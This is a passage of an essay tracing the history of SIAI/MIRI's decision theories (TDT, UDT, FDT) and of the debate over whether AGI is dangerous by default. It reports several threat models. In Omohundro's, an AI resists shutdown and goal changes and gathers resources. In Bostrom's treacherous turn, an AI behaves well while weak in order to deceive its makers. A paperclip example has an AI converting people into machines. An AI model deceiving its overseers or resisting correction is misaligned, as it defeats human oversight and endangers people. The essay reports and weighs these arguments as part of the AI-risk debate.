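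Dai showed that an agent that doesn't update still behaves as if it learned when that is useful. He described an urn with five red balls and five white ones, and an AI that earns points for predicting the next colour accurately. After one red ball is drawn, the AI's best output is a 4/9 chance of red, the same answer an ordinary agent would get by updating.

Dai's algorithm was also incomplete. It relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to guess the consequences of its own output, and he didn't know how to build one. But he described the rest precisely enough that he soon found a mistake. Suppose Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and gives each copy $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B without talking. The original UDT works out the best output for each number separately, so it can't ensure that the two outputs differ. In February 2010, according to the *Timeline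 of decision theory*, Dai published a corrected version that chooses a complete plan covering every possible input, such as "A if 1, B if 2".

So the delay was productive, but it doesn't deserve all the credit for UDT. Dai had sent an early form of the idea to a mailing list in March 2006. Others had similar ideas too. In May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a procedure by Joshua Von Korff that, like TDT, took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the other case. It isn't clear whether Von Korff ever wrote it up. The delay also frustrated at least one reader, who complained under Dai's post that people kept referring to TDT as though it were something real, and asked those who weren't Yudkowsky what they thought they were talking about.

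Dai's post prompted Yudkowsky to summarize TDT. Dai had asked why Yudkowsky never mentioned that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the result of a known calculation, since this would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky replied "All right, fine" on 19 August and posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which contains the calculators and the formula. He had been saying for a year and a half that the story was too long, but he stated the main idea in one sentence and most of the rest in a single post.

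The summary lists what he left out, including worked examples, his reasons for thinking an AI able to rewrite itself would need such a theory, and informal experiments he had run in a chat room. A full account would take a short book, and he doubted writing it was the best use of his time. He added that readers of his earlier posts on quantum mechanics could "extrapolate from past experience that I'm not bluffing".

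One reader used the summary to construct a case in which TDT loses. Omega runs a contest between its own AIs, which use TDT, and one that you submit. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma in which both score 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector scores 6 and its partner 0. If you submit a CDT program, each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of meeting another TDT agent or your program. If it cooperates, the other TDT agents will too, so it expects 2.5 points. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and your program defects and scores 6, whereas a TDT program would have scored 5.

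Yudkowsky found the example interesting but said that if he wanted to defend the theory, he would put the case outside its scope, because the AIs were responding to how your program decides as well as to what it decides. He had already stated that limit in July. But the limit was informal, so a reader couldn't be sure whether a new example refuted the theory or was just another unsolved problem. Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book covered some of the same puzzles, also worked from the summary's wording when he posted *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) the following February.

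### The vaporware argument

Some readers were less patient. In a LessWrong discussion after the summary came out, a commenter told Yudkowsky that real artists "ship" and that he hadn't. They called TDT "vaporware", a term for software that a company announces but never releases, and asked what great work would survive if a bus hit him tomorrow.

Yudkowsky replied that Dai and some others had understood the theory, and that any philosophically competent person who had read the books he recommended could rebuild it from the summary. He said the only part of the work he enjoyed was figuring things out, and he complained that critics kept raising the bar. They first wanted him to invent something new, and when he did, they wanted it in a journal. He expected them to ask next for prominent supporters and then for the agreement of the whole field.

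Dai gave the best answer when he said the summary was "not enough for me to try to find flaws in it", and Dai's standard comes from that remark. The standard also deals with the complaint about the bar, because it doesn't require a journal or famous supporters, and an author who has met it once doesn't have to meet it again.

Dai then asked what would happen if TDT were flawed. A reader trying to rebuild it would get stuck, unless they made the same mistake as Yudkowsky. Without a complete text to check their attempt against, they couldn't tell whether the theory had a hole, the summary had left out a step, or they weren't good enough at decision theory. Yudkowsky could sincerely blame the reader for the failure. Dai expected most people in this position to give up or never start. Yudkowsky would then hear mainly from people who had succeeded, and the theory would look sounder than it was.

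Another commenter had similarly concluded that checking TDT would mean doing the hard parts himself, and that even then he wouldn't trust his own reasoning without years of study in related fields. He thought it would be easier to invent the theory from scratch, or to earn money and donate it to SIAI to get somebody to finish TDT.

Yudkowsky answered Dai by describing more exactly what he had. He already knew of a couple of flaws, one of which Dai had fixed. He knew how to formalise two main parts of the theory, the formula and the diagram of causes. He had written out the formula, but it contained a "black box" that he hadn't finished formalising. For the diagram, he relied on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's published mathematics. Pearl's methods didn't cover logical uncertainty, and Yudkowsky could describe his own addition only intuitively. He said that attaching Greek letters to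 the vague parts to make them look finished would be "status-seeking and self-deception", and he refused to do it.

He was right about the Greek letters. But he was also conceding that the summary was incomplete partly because the theory itself was incomplete, which a reader who had seen only the word "solved" wouldn't have guessed.

### A hundred pages and no algorithm

The full account was circulating by the end of September 2010, without Yudkowsky having done a PhD. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that TDT takes one box, gives the causal answer in a medical puzzle similar to the smoking one, and cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. He adds that CDT and EDT agents, given the option, would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems.

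One reader had worried that Yudkowsky had already revealed enough for somebody to "scoop" him, and was surprised by how much more the manuscript contained than the summary. Another praised the first half for its clear explanations of tricky points, such as why Pearl's approach to causation is useful, but found no formal advance on what LessWrong readers already knew.

Many readers had been waiting for the formal part. One gave up after about 25 of the 111 pages, skipped ahead to the section "The timeless decision procedure", and found the words "I delay the formal presentation of a timeless decision algorithm". As far as this reader could tell, Yudkowsky never came back to it. The manuscript ended with a note that it broke off there, though SIAI had apparently announced it as completed. Another reader noticed that the promised demonstration of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was also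 missing. A tidier version came out in 2011 with a proper list of references and without the note, but with hardly any new text.

The manuscript, then, covered only part of the theory. Yudkowsky told an interviewer in 2011 that he planned to write a book on rationality and spend at least a year studying mathematics before returning to decision theory. SIAI gave the write-up to someone else. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that a newly hired researcher, Alex Altair, was working on a paper about TDT.

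### Functional decision theory and its critics

The formal paper appeared on 13 October 2017. Yudkowsky wrote it with Nate Soares, MIRI's director, and they called the theory functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended each option in its situation. Like a UDT agent, it ignores some of what it can see. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and it can see a million dollars in one, it still takes only that box, because agents who would take both rarely find a million dollars there.

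The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his report. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, writes that he recommended major revisions, but the editors, who had already seen one revised version, rejected the paper. He thought it made a significant point and could have been accepted after more work. He blamed the rejection mainly on unclear and inaccurate writing, not on Yudkowsky and Soares being outsiders.

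Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong. If you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once, then under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz found this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

In his next, stranger example, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, and its followers end up with worse lives than people who follow CDT, which is awkward for a theory whose main selling point is that its followers do better.

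A commenter objected that such cases are impossible when predictors are perfect, because a blackmailer who predicted perfectly would never have approached an FDT agent. Schwarz answered that his predictors make occasional mistakes. Defenders can still reply that the mistakes are rare and FDT agents do better on average. Schwarz more or less accepted this for blackmail, but he didn't think average success was the right test of a choice. He would rather give a CDT agent different desires. For example, if two prisoners are copies of each other and each cares as much about the other's sentence as about their own, staying silent is never worse for them than confessing and is sometimes much better, even according to CDT.

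William MacAskill, another philosopher, posted a harsher case on LessWrong in 2019. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to go right, and she left a note saying so. FDT tells you to take the left-hand box. That looks absurd to someone reading the note, but someone choosing a policy before the prediction might well accept such a tiny risk of death to save $100, as people do when they drive somewhere to get a discount. The two sides disagree about whether to judge the policy or the act, and examples alone probably won't settle it.

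Schwarz's technical criticisms show more clearly what the paper had achieved as a publication. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that the philosopher James Joyce's theorem supporting CDT carries over easily to FDT. Schwarz could name the page of Joyce's book and the two conditions that he thought FDT breaks. He also pointed out that they had ignored two similar theories, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. Nobody could have made the first objection to the theory that Yudkowsky called solved in 2009. By Dai's standard, Yudkowsky had kept his promise to write up his decision theory by 2017.

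A related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also got into a journal. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein announced it in March 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020. In the title problem, a man in Damascus learns that Death has predicted where he will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. Under CDT, he should flee to Aleppo if he decides to stay, but he should stay if he decides to flee. Under FDT, his decision determines both where he goes and where Death waits. He will die either way, so FDT recommends staying in Damascus because it saves the fare.

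### The gaps he admitted in 2009

UDT and FDT both answer the problem of Omega's coin. The pie problem may have no solution of the kind Yudkowsky wanted, since an empty core means no division is stable.

Researchers have made partial progress on agents whose choices depend on each other's. In 2014 a group that included MIRI researchers studied programs that can read each other's code. One of them cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of it cooperate, and the proof uses Löb's theorem, which had blocked the self-modifying AI in the tiling paper. This doesn't help much with agents that bargain by committing first. In August 2009 Yudkowsky had already wondered whether TDT agents might threaten to defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, and had called the question of "who acts first" open. People on LessWrong now call the general difficulty "commitment races",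 and it seems to have no accepted solution.

The black box in the 2009 formula, the □→, is also still there. An agent using FDT has to suppose that a mathematical function gives a result that it doesn't in fact give, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. Schwarz observes that if FDT in fact takes one box, supposing that it takes both implies that the second box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares flagged this in 2017 as the main open question for their theory, and there still seems to be no generally accepted answer. The question belongs to the "matters of mathematical representation" that Yudkowsky had listed as left over when he called the problem solved.

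## Had anyone published the argument that AGI would be dangerous by default?

SIAI wanted a theory of Friendly AI because it thought that an AGI built without one would probably kill everyone. By 2010, Goertzel doubted that anyone had shown this. SIAI had helped to fund his OpenCog project in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research there and was still an adviser. In October 2010, Goertzel (2010) wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject without finding "a clear logical argument". He offered to revise the post if somebody sent him a link.

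Goertzel used the name "the Scary Idea" for the claim that people who make progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design are highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might wipe people out, as he thought nanotechnology and biotechnology might, but he disputed that this was "highly likely".

Goertzel had a personal reason for raising it. Readers of his blog had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, and one compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. Some wrote that SIAI had "proved" that a successful OpenCog would kill everyone. Goertzel stressed that these readers were not SIAI's leaders. SIAI had published no such proof, so its followers were treating an argument they had never seen as proven.

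### Goertzel builds the argument himself

Goertzel put together a version from conversations and blog posts. The full essay, which the futurist think tank IEET also carried, has four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel found this fairly plausible, though he wondered whether enough real-world intelligence brings some empathy with it.
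- Human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them. Goertzel thought human values were robust, since they already take many forms and have changed throughout history.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people will have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought this very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be gradual.
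- A hard takeoff from any design that isn't provably Friendly will very probably produce an AGI that ignores people's right to exist. Goertzel had no strong sense of the odds and expected to learn more by experimenting with early AGIs.

He accepted that the conclusion followed if the premises were true. The premises are that an unproven AGI would probably take off and that the result would then probably be fatal. If each "probably" means 80%, the chance of disaster by this route is 64%, which is alarming but far from certainty. For the chance to reach 95%, each step would have to be about 97.5% likely.

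Goertzel explained his objection to the first premise more fully in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange with Muehlhauser, who was running SIAI by then. In 2010, Anna Salamon of SIAI had given a guest lecture to a class that Goertzel taught with his father at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. His own plan was to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it carefully. Salamon, he said, fell back on the point that the risk was above zero and the stakes were very high.

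Goertzel recalled having nearly the same debate with five other people from SIAI, including Yudkowsky. In a comment, he described how these talks usually went. The SIAI person would tell him that the argument was complex but that he would understand it if he read LessWrong. Goertzel would say that he had read it and ask where to find a systematic version. The SIAI person would answer that nobody who knew the argument had had time to write it out.

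This is only Goertzel's account, and Muehlhauser sympathised on the condition that Goertzel was remembering correctly. But the objection is a good one. A dart thrown at a world map will probably land in the sea, which tells you little about where pilots land. SIAI needed to show that a careful designer would do hardly better than chance.

Goertzel also needed to argue for his position, since the claim that a good upbringing will make an AGI safe needs as much proof as the claim that it will fail. He suspected that nobody could build a superintelligent AI devoted to reshaping every molecule into Mickey Mouse, because the goal was "out of sync with the Cosmos". He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and said he would rather spend his time building AGI.

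After the 2010 essay, Michael Anissimov, a long-time SIAI staff member, told Goertzel that he would write a systematic, rigorous argument for the Scary Idea and show it to him. He had not done so by March 2012, and no such text seems to have appeared since, so his promise counts as abandoned. Goertzel asked SIAI to repudiate the idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser agreed to state publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at SIAI and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He also said he would write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it.

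### "Simple and direct"

Some LessWrong readers thought the complaint was strange. One said Goertzel's reconstruction was exactly what they had been reading on the site. Another thought he had got the second premise wrong, because the worry was that programmers would underestimate how hard human values are to implement, not that the values would drift afterwards. If critics have to assemble an argument themselves, its supporters can always deny that they hold the step the critics refute.

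When someone asked for a single link, the best anyone offered was Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk, with a warning that the whole argument was too large for one paper. The next best was *What I Think, If Not Why*, in which Yudkowsky listed his positions without giving reasons. Another reader went through the chapter's 44 pages and found nothing much like the argument Goertzel wanted.

In 2012 a reader of the dialogue insisted that the argument was "simple and direct". The reader argued that a hard takeoff makes an AI almost all-powerful, and that its goals become fixed during the takeoff. On this view, the results will be horrible unless those goals include everything that people value, and an AI is very unlikely to arrive at human values by itself. This is a useful summary, but it mostly restates the premises that Goertzel had rejected. One defender conceded in the discussion that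 the last two steps were hard to support with technical arguments.

Some of the best reasoning was in the comments. One reader argued that a smart AGI would spare people because it could gain from trading with them. This argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Two people replied that this only shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them. If a person can make one paperclip an hour, and an AI could turn that person and their food supply into a machine that makes a hundred, the AI would gain more by converting the person than by trading with them. This reply answers the trade argument quite well, but it was halfway down a comment thread, where an AGI builder would have had to find it.

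### What a reader could find in 2010

Yudkowsky's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, came out in 2008 in an academic collection that Bostrom co-edited. It compares a self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission in the reactor set off 1.0006 more on average, so the reaction grew. At 0.9994 it would have died away. Likewise, if each improvement to an AI leads to 0.9994 further ones on average, a single improvement leads to about 1,700 in total before the process stops. At 1.0006 the process keeps growing.

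So a very small change could turn slow progress into an explosion. But we can't infer from the comparison whether AI will cross the threshold. Yudkowsky said he could not calculate this, but that in his opinion sharp jumps were the most probable outcome.

The chapter has a better reply to Goertzel's plan to bring an AGI up carefully. Yudkowsky retells a story, probably apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well in their tests but failed in use, because all the photographs with tanks were from cloudy days and it had learned to recognise clouds. The same could happen when an AGI becomes far smarter than its teachers. Wilson had mentioned this risk in passing when he criticised Loosemore's experiments. It is a good reason not to trust a well-behaved young AGI, but it doesn't show that disaster is highly likely.

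Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, also from 2008, explains why an AI with a harmless goal might be dangerous. A robot whose only goal is to play chess well has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play when it's off. It also has a reason to get more computers, which would help it play better, and, like any AI with a fixed goal, to stop people from changing that goal. Goertzel objected that the argument works only if many AIs compete for resources, but the chess robot has these reasons even without rivals. A more serious limitation is that Omohundro assumes a machine that plans ahead to achieve its goals and has no other goals that would restrain it.

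Readers could find an argument that values are fragile in Yudkowsky's January 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind with nearly all of our values but without boredom, which might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. The example supports the idea that leaving out one value could have very bad results, but it doesn't show how often a careful designer would leave one out.

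The takeoff premise had received the most public scrutiny, in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson pointed out that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Another such shift might bring the doubling time down to weeks. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because progress comes from many small innovations that spread between firms. He thought it very unlikely that one project would suddenly outgrow everyone else.

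Yudkowsky replied that the human brain had stayed much the same throughout that history. An AI that redesigned its own mind would be improving the very mind that makes the improvements, so past growth rates were little evidence of how fast it would progress. A small team might therefore find the last missing insight and get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Near the end of the debate, Hanson wrote a post called *What Core Argument?*, complaining that people kept sending him back to the core of Yudkowsky's argument and that there was not much there. Readers disagreed about who argued better. Two people who later discussed the debate on LessWrong had found Hanson's failure to answer the arguments so striking that it persuaded them of the opposite view, and one recalled that Yudkowsky had asked him for a breakdown of his probabilities and apparently never got one. The exchange met Dai's standard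 on takeoff, because each man could identify and dispute a definite assumption of the other's. The two men said much less about what a superintelligent AI would want.

In 2012, Goertzel held up Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* to SIAI as a model. Chalmers numbered his premises and considered what could defeat each of them. One crucial premise was the proportionality thesis, roughly that a machine somewhat better than its makers can design a successor that is better again by at least as large a factor. He thought denying this thesis was the most promising way to resist the argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who later replied in a journal concentrated on it. But he concluded only that machines would become vastly more intelligent than people. He left open whether they would share our values, so a reader could accept every step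 without reaching the Scary Idea.

Muehlhauser wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written such a paper ten years earlier, and feared that without Chalmers people would still be waiting for one. Goertzel's complaint was therefore largely justified. By October 2010 a diligent reader could find some argument for each of his premises, but nobody had combined them or shown how they supported the conclusion "highly likely".

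### Kruel asks for the numbers

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, had already asked for something similar. He was an SIAI donor who said he had no formal education beyond primary school. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (August 2010), he listed claims he could not judge, such as the possibility of runaway superhuman AI and the odds of sudden rather than slow growth. He asked whether SIAI had evidence for them or was merely following a philosophy.

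Yudkowsky was busy preparing for SIAI's annual conference and told readers who wanted links to go and find them. He also said that Kruel should multiply the value of each cause by the probability that its claims were true, and give everything to the cause with the highest result. This is standard expected-value advice, but Kruel was asking for the probabilities. Yudkowsky apologised when he learned that Kruel was a donor, explaining that he had mistaken him for someone looking for an excuse not to get involved.

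Other readers gave better answers. One used chess ratings to address whether machines could be far smarter than people. A new grandmaster has about 2500 points, Garry Kasparov had 2851 at his peak, and the program Rybka had 3265, so Rybka was further above Kasparov than Kasparov was above a new grandmaster. This answers the question clearly for chess, but general intelligence may not work the same way.

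Another reader argued that whether AI arrived quickly or slowly, the future would drift away from what people value unless somebody deliberately steered it, so the work should start now. This is a good case for research because it doesn't depend on the disputed takeoff forecast, but it doesn't support the claim that Goertzel would probably kill everyone.

By January 2011, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* had more than 500 comments, and Kruel thought he could do much better. He had made a second attempt in November 2010 with *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a response to Goertzel's essay. He wanted SIAI to state its probabilities, show how it had arrived at them, compare AI with other threats to human survival, and account for the many experts who disagreed. His models were Hanson's estimate of the chance that we live in a simulation, and the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex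 Tabarrok's calculation of how much it is worth spending to deflect asteroids.

One person replied that in their "professional opinion" such a paper would not be useful, and invited Kruel to write it himself. Another promised to write up their own rough calculations if they got the chance, but doesn't seem to have done so. A third pointed out that nobody had any data, so the numbers would be order-of-magnitude guesses that critics could attack. Kruel answered that he wanted formulas with variables, so that people who disagreed could put in their own values. This was a good reply. If the numbers are guesses, writers can publish wide ranges, but they can't justifiably also tell a developer that his project is almost certain to be fatal.

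One reader thought that Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 at about 50%, and the chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe at about 20%. The product is 10%, which is very high for the end of humanity but far from "almost sure". Goertzel had listed Bostrom among the people who knew SIAI's views well and didn't accept the Scary Idea.

Another reader defended the Holocaust comparison with arithmetic. With 6.5 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone means 6.5 million expected deaths. Someone else replied that if the same AI also had a 0.2% chance of saving everyone, the people who refused to start it would have the deaths on their conscience. Both calculations are correct, but neither reader had a source for the percentages.

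Goertzel predicted that a formal version of the argument would show its premises to be so uncertain that nobody could say with confidence whether an unproven AGI would lead to disaster.

### Karnofsky's critique

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) found SIAI's case "both wrong and poorly argued". He could not find a sufficiently concise statement of it, so he wrote his own, as Goertzel had. For a long time he assumed that the gaps he saw came from his own lack of expertise, but after many discussions with SIAI's supporters and other knowledgeable people, he decided that the gaps were real.

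Karnofsky's first objection was that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety and found no error, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because people would be relying on a complicated theory that they had never tested. He quoted Dai's point that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find an error in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure. His objection also conceded a great deal to SIAI, since it implied that an all-powerful machine pursuing a goal would probably be fatal even if its makers were extremely careful.

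The main disagreement was about whether an AGI had to be an agent. Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools such as Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the user, whereas an agent would carry out the action it judged best. He argued that nearly all software runs as a tool, so an AGI could probably do the same, and people could use it to study safety. He complained that SIAI had published practically nothing on this. Omohundro, in his paper, and Muehlhauser and Salamon, in SIAI's latest introduction, all assumed that an AGI would be an agent.

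That June, Yudkowsky replied that a driver can look at a route and see whether it makes sense, but nobody could check a superintelligent plan for the world economy just by looking at it. He added that a program would already need to know a great deal about human values to pick out the consequences people would care about. One commenter added that people will have strong incentives to build agents, because a program that only advises a human stock trader will lose to one that trades by itself within milliseconds. These are good replies, but they didn't appear until 2012 because nobody had stated the assumption clearly enough for anyone to attack it. Muehlhauser had seen a draft of Karnofsky's post and agreed that its complaints were either correct or concerned points that SIAI had not addressed clearly in writing.

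### The move into print

SIAI was already changing how it published. According to *Three new papers on AI risk* (2012), a notice on LessWrong, its researchers and associates had published five peer-reviewed papers between 2000 and 2011. Of the three that were out when Goertzel complained, only Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk was about the danger of AGI. The other two covered how general intelligence is organised and biases in how people judge risks.

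The notice listed eight more papers for 2012. Four of those were delayed until 2013, but four others appeared in 2012, so the total was still eight. That count slightly overstates SIAI's own output. Sotala, who wrote or co-wrote three of the papers, joined its staff only late that year, and two were by Hibbard, the critic from 2005, who was now an SIAI research associate.

The most important of the three new papers was Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*, which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Together they explain how a very intelligent machine could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.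 They don't show that a designer who wants a kind machine will fail to make one.

In November 2012, *Desired articles on AI risk?* (Muehlhauser, 2012) listed 17 forthcoming articles and books by SIAI's researchers and others.

| Work announced in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Book, 2014, with a new subtitle |
| Eden and others (editors), *Singularity Hypotheses* | Dated 2012; SIAI expected its chapters in 2013 |
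| Callaghan (editor), *Singularity Hypotheses, Vol. 2* | 2017, as *The Technological Singularity* |
| Armstrong on the orthogonality thesis | Journal article, 2013 |
| Sotala and others on responses to AGI risk | MIRI report, 2013; journal article, 2014 |
| Armstrong and Sotala on predicting AI | Conference paper, 2012 |
| Altair on decision algorithms | MIRI report, 2013 |
| Dewey on decisions about causal models | Conference paper, 2012 |
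| Yampolskiy on reward functions | Journal article, 2014, apparently under a new title |
| Kornai on bounding the impact of AGI | Journal article, 2014 |
| Ted Goertzel on minimising the risks of AGI | Journal article, 2014, apparently under a new title |
| Brundage on the limits of machine ethics | Journal article, 2014 |
| Potapov and Rodionov on universal empathy | Journal article, 2014 |
| Shulman on untrustworthy brain emulations | Seems never to have appeared |
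| Sandberg on the ethics of brain emulations | Journal article, 2014 |
| Hanson on a society of brain emulations | Apparently became a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016 |
| Omohundro on autonomous technology | Journal article, 2014 |

If the two retitled articles are the same papers, 15 of the 17 appeared, most of them in less than two years. Hanson's seems to have grown into a larger work, and only Shulman's is missing. This suggests that people usually deliver a promised work when it already has a title, an author and a conference or publisher. Seven of the articles came out in one special issue of a journal, which also carried Ben Goertzel's own design for an AGI that keeps its goals as it improves itself.

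But few of the 17 were about Goertzel's premises. Muehlhauser's post also listed 26 articles that he wished somebody were writing, including "Will Values Converge?", "AI Takeoff Scenarios", "Intelligence Explosion: The Proportionality Thesis" and "AI Will Be Maleficent by Default". Two years after Goertzel's essay, the main steps of the argument were still on SIAI's wish list. One reader objected that some of the titles assumed their conclusions before anyone had done the research.

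Yudkowsky took up one of these subjects himself in 2013, in a long report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He restated the takeoff dispute as a question about returns, asking how much more intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. He thought the evidence from human evolution favored fast growth, since fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced enormous gains in ability. He presented much of the report as a list of open problems.

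Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the first text to put the whole argument together. Bostrom treats the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving an AI divided by how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of that effort itself, the gains compound unless the remaining improvements get harder just as quickly. A project that gets far enough ahead could gain decisive power over everyone else. Bostrom then adds his two theses about motivation in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?"

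He also answers Goertzel's plan directly. A clever AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people will then trust it and let it grow. Bostrom calls its later change of behaviour the treacherous turn. Good behaviour in an AI's childhood is therefore weak evidence of its goals. This argument is stronger than the tank story, because here the AI deceives its makers on purpose.

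Readers could now inspect the whole argument. But Bostrom concluded only that catastrophe was a *plausible* default outcome, which was a more moderate claim than the one Salamon reportedly made at Rutgers. He was also an Oxford philosopher writing for himself. For both reasons, his work didn't fulfill SIAI's promise.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky published his own book-length version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Nate Soares in September 2025. They argue that companies train modern AIs rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose or predict what the AIs will end up wanting. In their view, the AIs' preferences will almost certainly differ from ours, and a powerful enough AI will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its preferences. They add that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to do this, and the ideas must then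 work the first time on one that is strong enough.

Goertzel, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), called this "basically the same story" that Yudkowsky had been telling for 15 to 20 years. He said his own answer had not changed much either, and again objected that nobody will pick a mind at random. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025), John Clark, who had been on a mailing list with both men in the late 1990s, agreed with nearly everything in Goertzel's reply.

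But the objection about random minds is weaker than it was in 2010, because the book names the process that will produce the mind. That process is training by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well and had children, and one result was people who enjoy ice cream, which nobody could easily have predicted. They expect the preferences that come out of training to be just as surprising, and a critic now has to say what is wrong with the comparison.

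In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain ends up knowing, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. Children who grow up where everyone thinks it is wrong to lend money at interest will very likely think so too. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious stake in the debate.

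This weakens the comparison considerably but doesn't settle the matter, because training rewards behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues liken suspecting an AI on these grounds to suspecting a coworker who brings in home-made cookies of trying to poison the office. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about what people are like, and the two sides disagree about whether a trained AI resembles a person.

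They also dispute the claim that there will be only one try. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily and not nearly powerful enough to take over the world. If AIs pass through a similar middle stage, engineers can find problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who try to enslave dragons and get roasted when the dragons grow up, however slowly they grow. Their story assumes that nobody learns anything useful from young dragons, which is the point Yudkowsky and Soares needed to prove.

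Collier, who does worry about superintelligent AI, pointed out the same gap in her review, *More Was Possible* (2025). She complained that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and then relies on it to explain why early AIs can't teach us how to control later ones. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. She also noticed that he had drawn the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to craft AIs by hand, and that the book now cites the fact that AIs are "grown" as evidence for it. People can have several good reasons for one belief, but when a reason disappears and confidence stays the same, readers may fairly ask how much the confidence depended on that reason. Collier advised anyone who wanted "the real argument" to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts.

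Fifteen years earlier, SIAI's supporters had referred Goertzel to the same posts. Much more is available now, including MIRI's *The Problem*, a free introduction to the case that appeared some months before the book. Barnett and colleagues still found "no standard argument to respond to". They thought the book came closer to one than anything else, but complained that it did not lay out its premises cleanly.

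The book reaches the conclusion Goertzel objected to in 2010, but by a different argument. It now starts from how AIs are trained instead of from a randomly chosen mind, and Yudkowsky no longer thinks he needs a hard takeoff, which the argument once depended on. By Dai's standard, he and Soares have published the part about what AIs will want, since Barnett and colleagues could find a specific step and dispute it. They have not published a reason to think that nothing people learn from weaker AIs will be enough to make stronger ones safe. Without that, the book supports the claim that everyone could die much better than the claim that everyone will, so SIAI's Scary Idea counts as partly written up.

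## Why did arguments stay unpublished, and what did publishing cost?

People who left an argument unpublished usually gave a reason, most often that they had no time or that the argument was too long. Others said they lacked academic credentials, had to protect a company's secrets, or thought publishing would be dangerous. Any of these can be a good reason to hold something back, but often doesn't justify giving readers nothing to check. Another likely reason, which hardly anyone mentioned, is that a definite proposal gives critics something to quote.

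### Time, length and credentials

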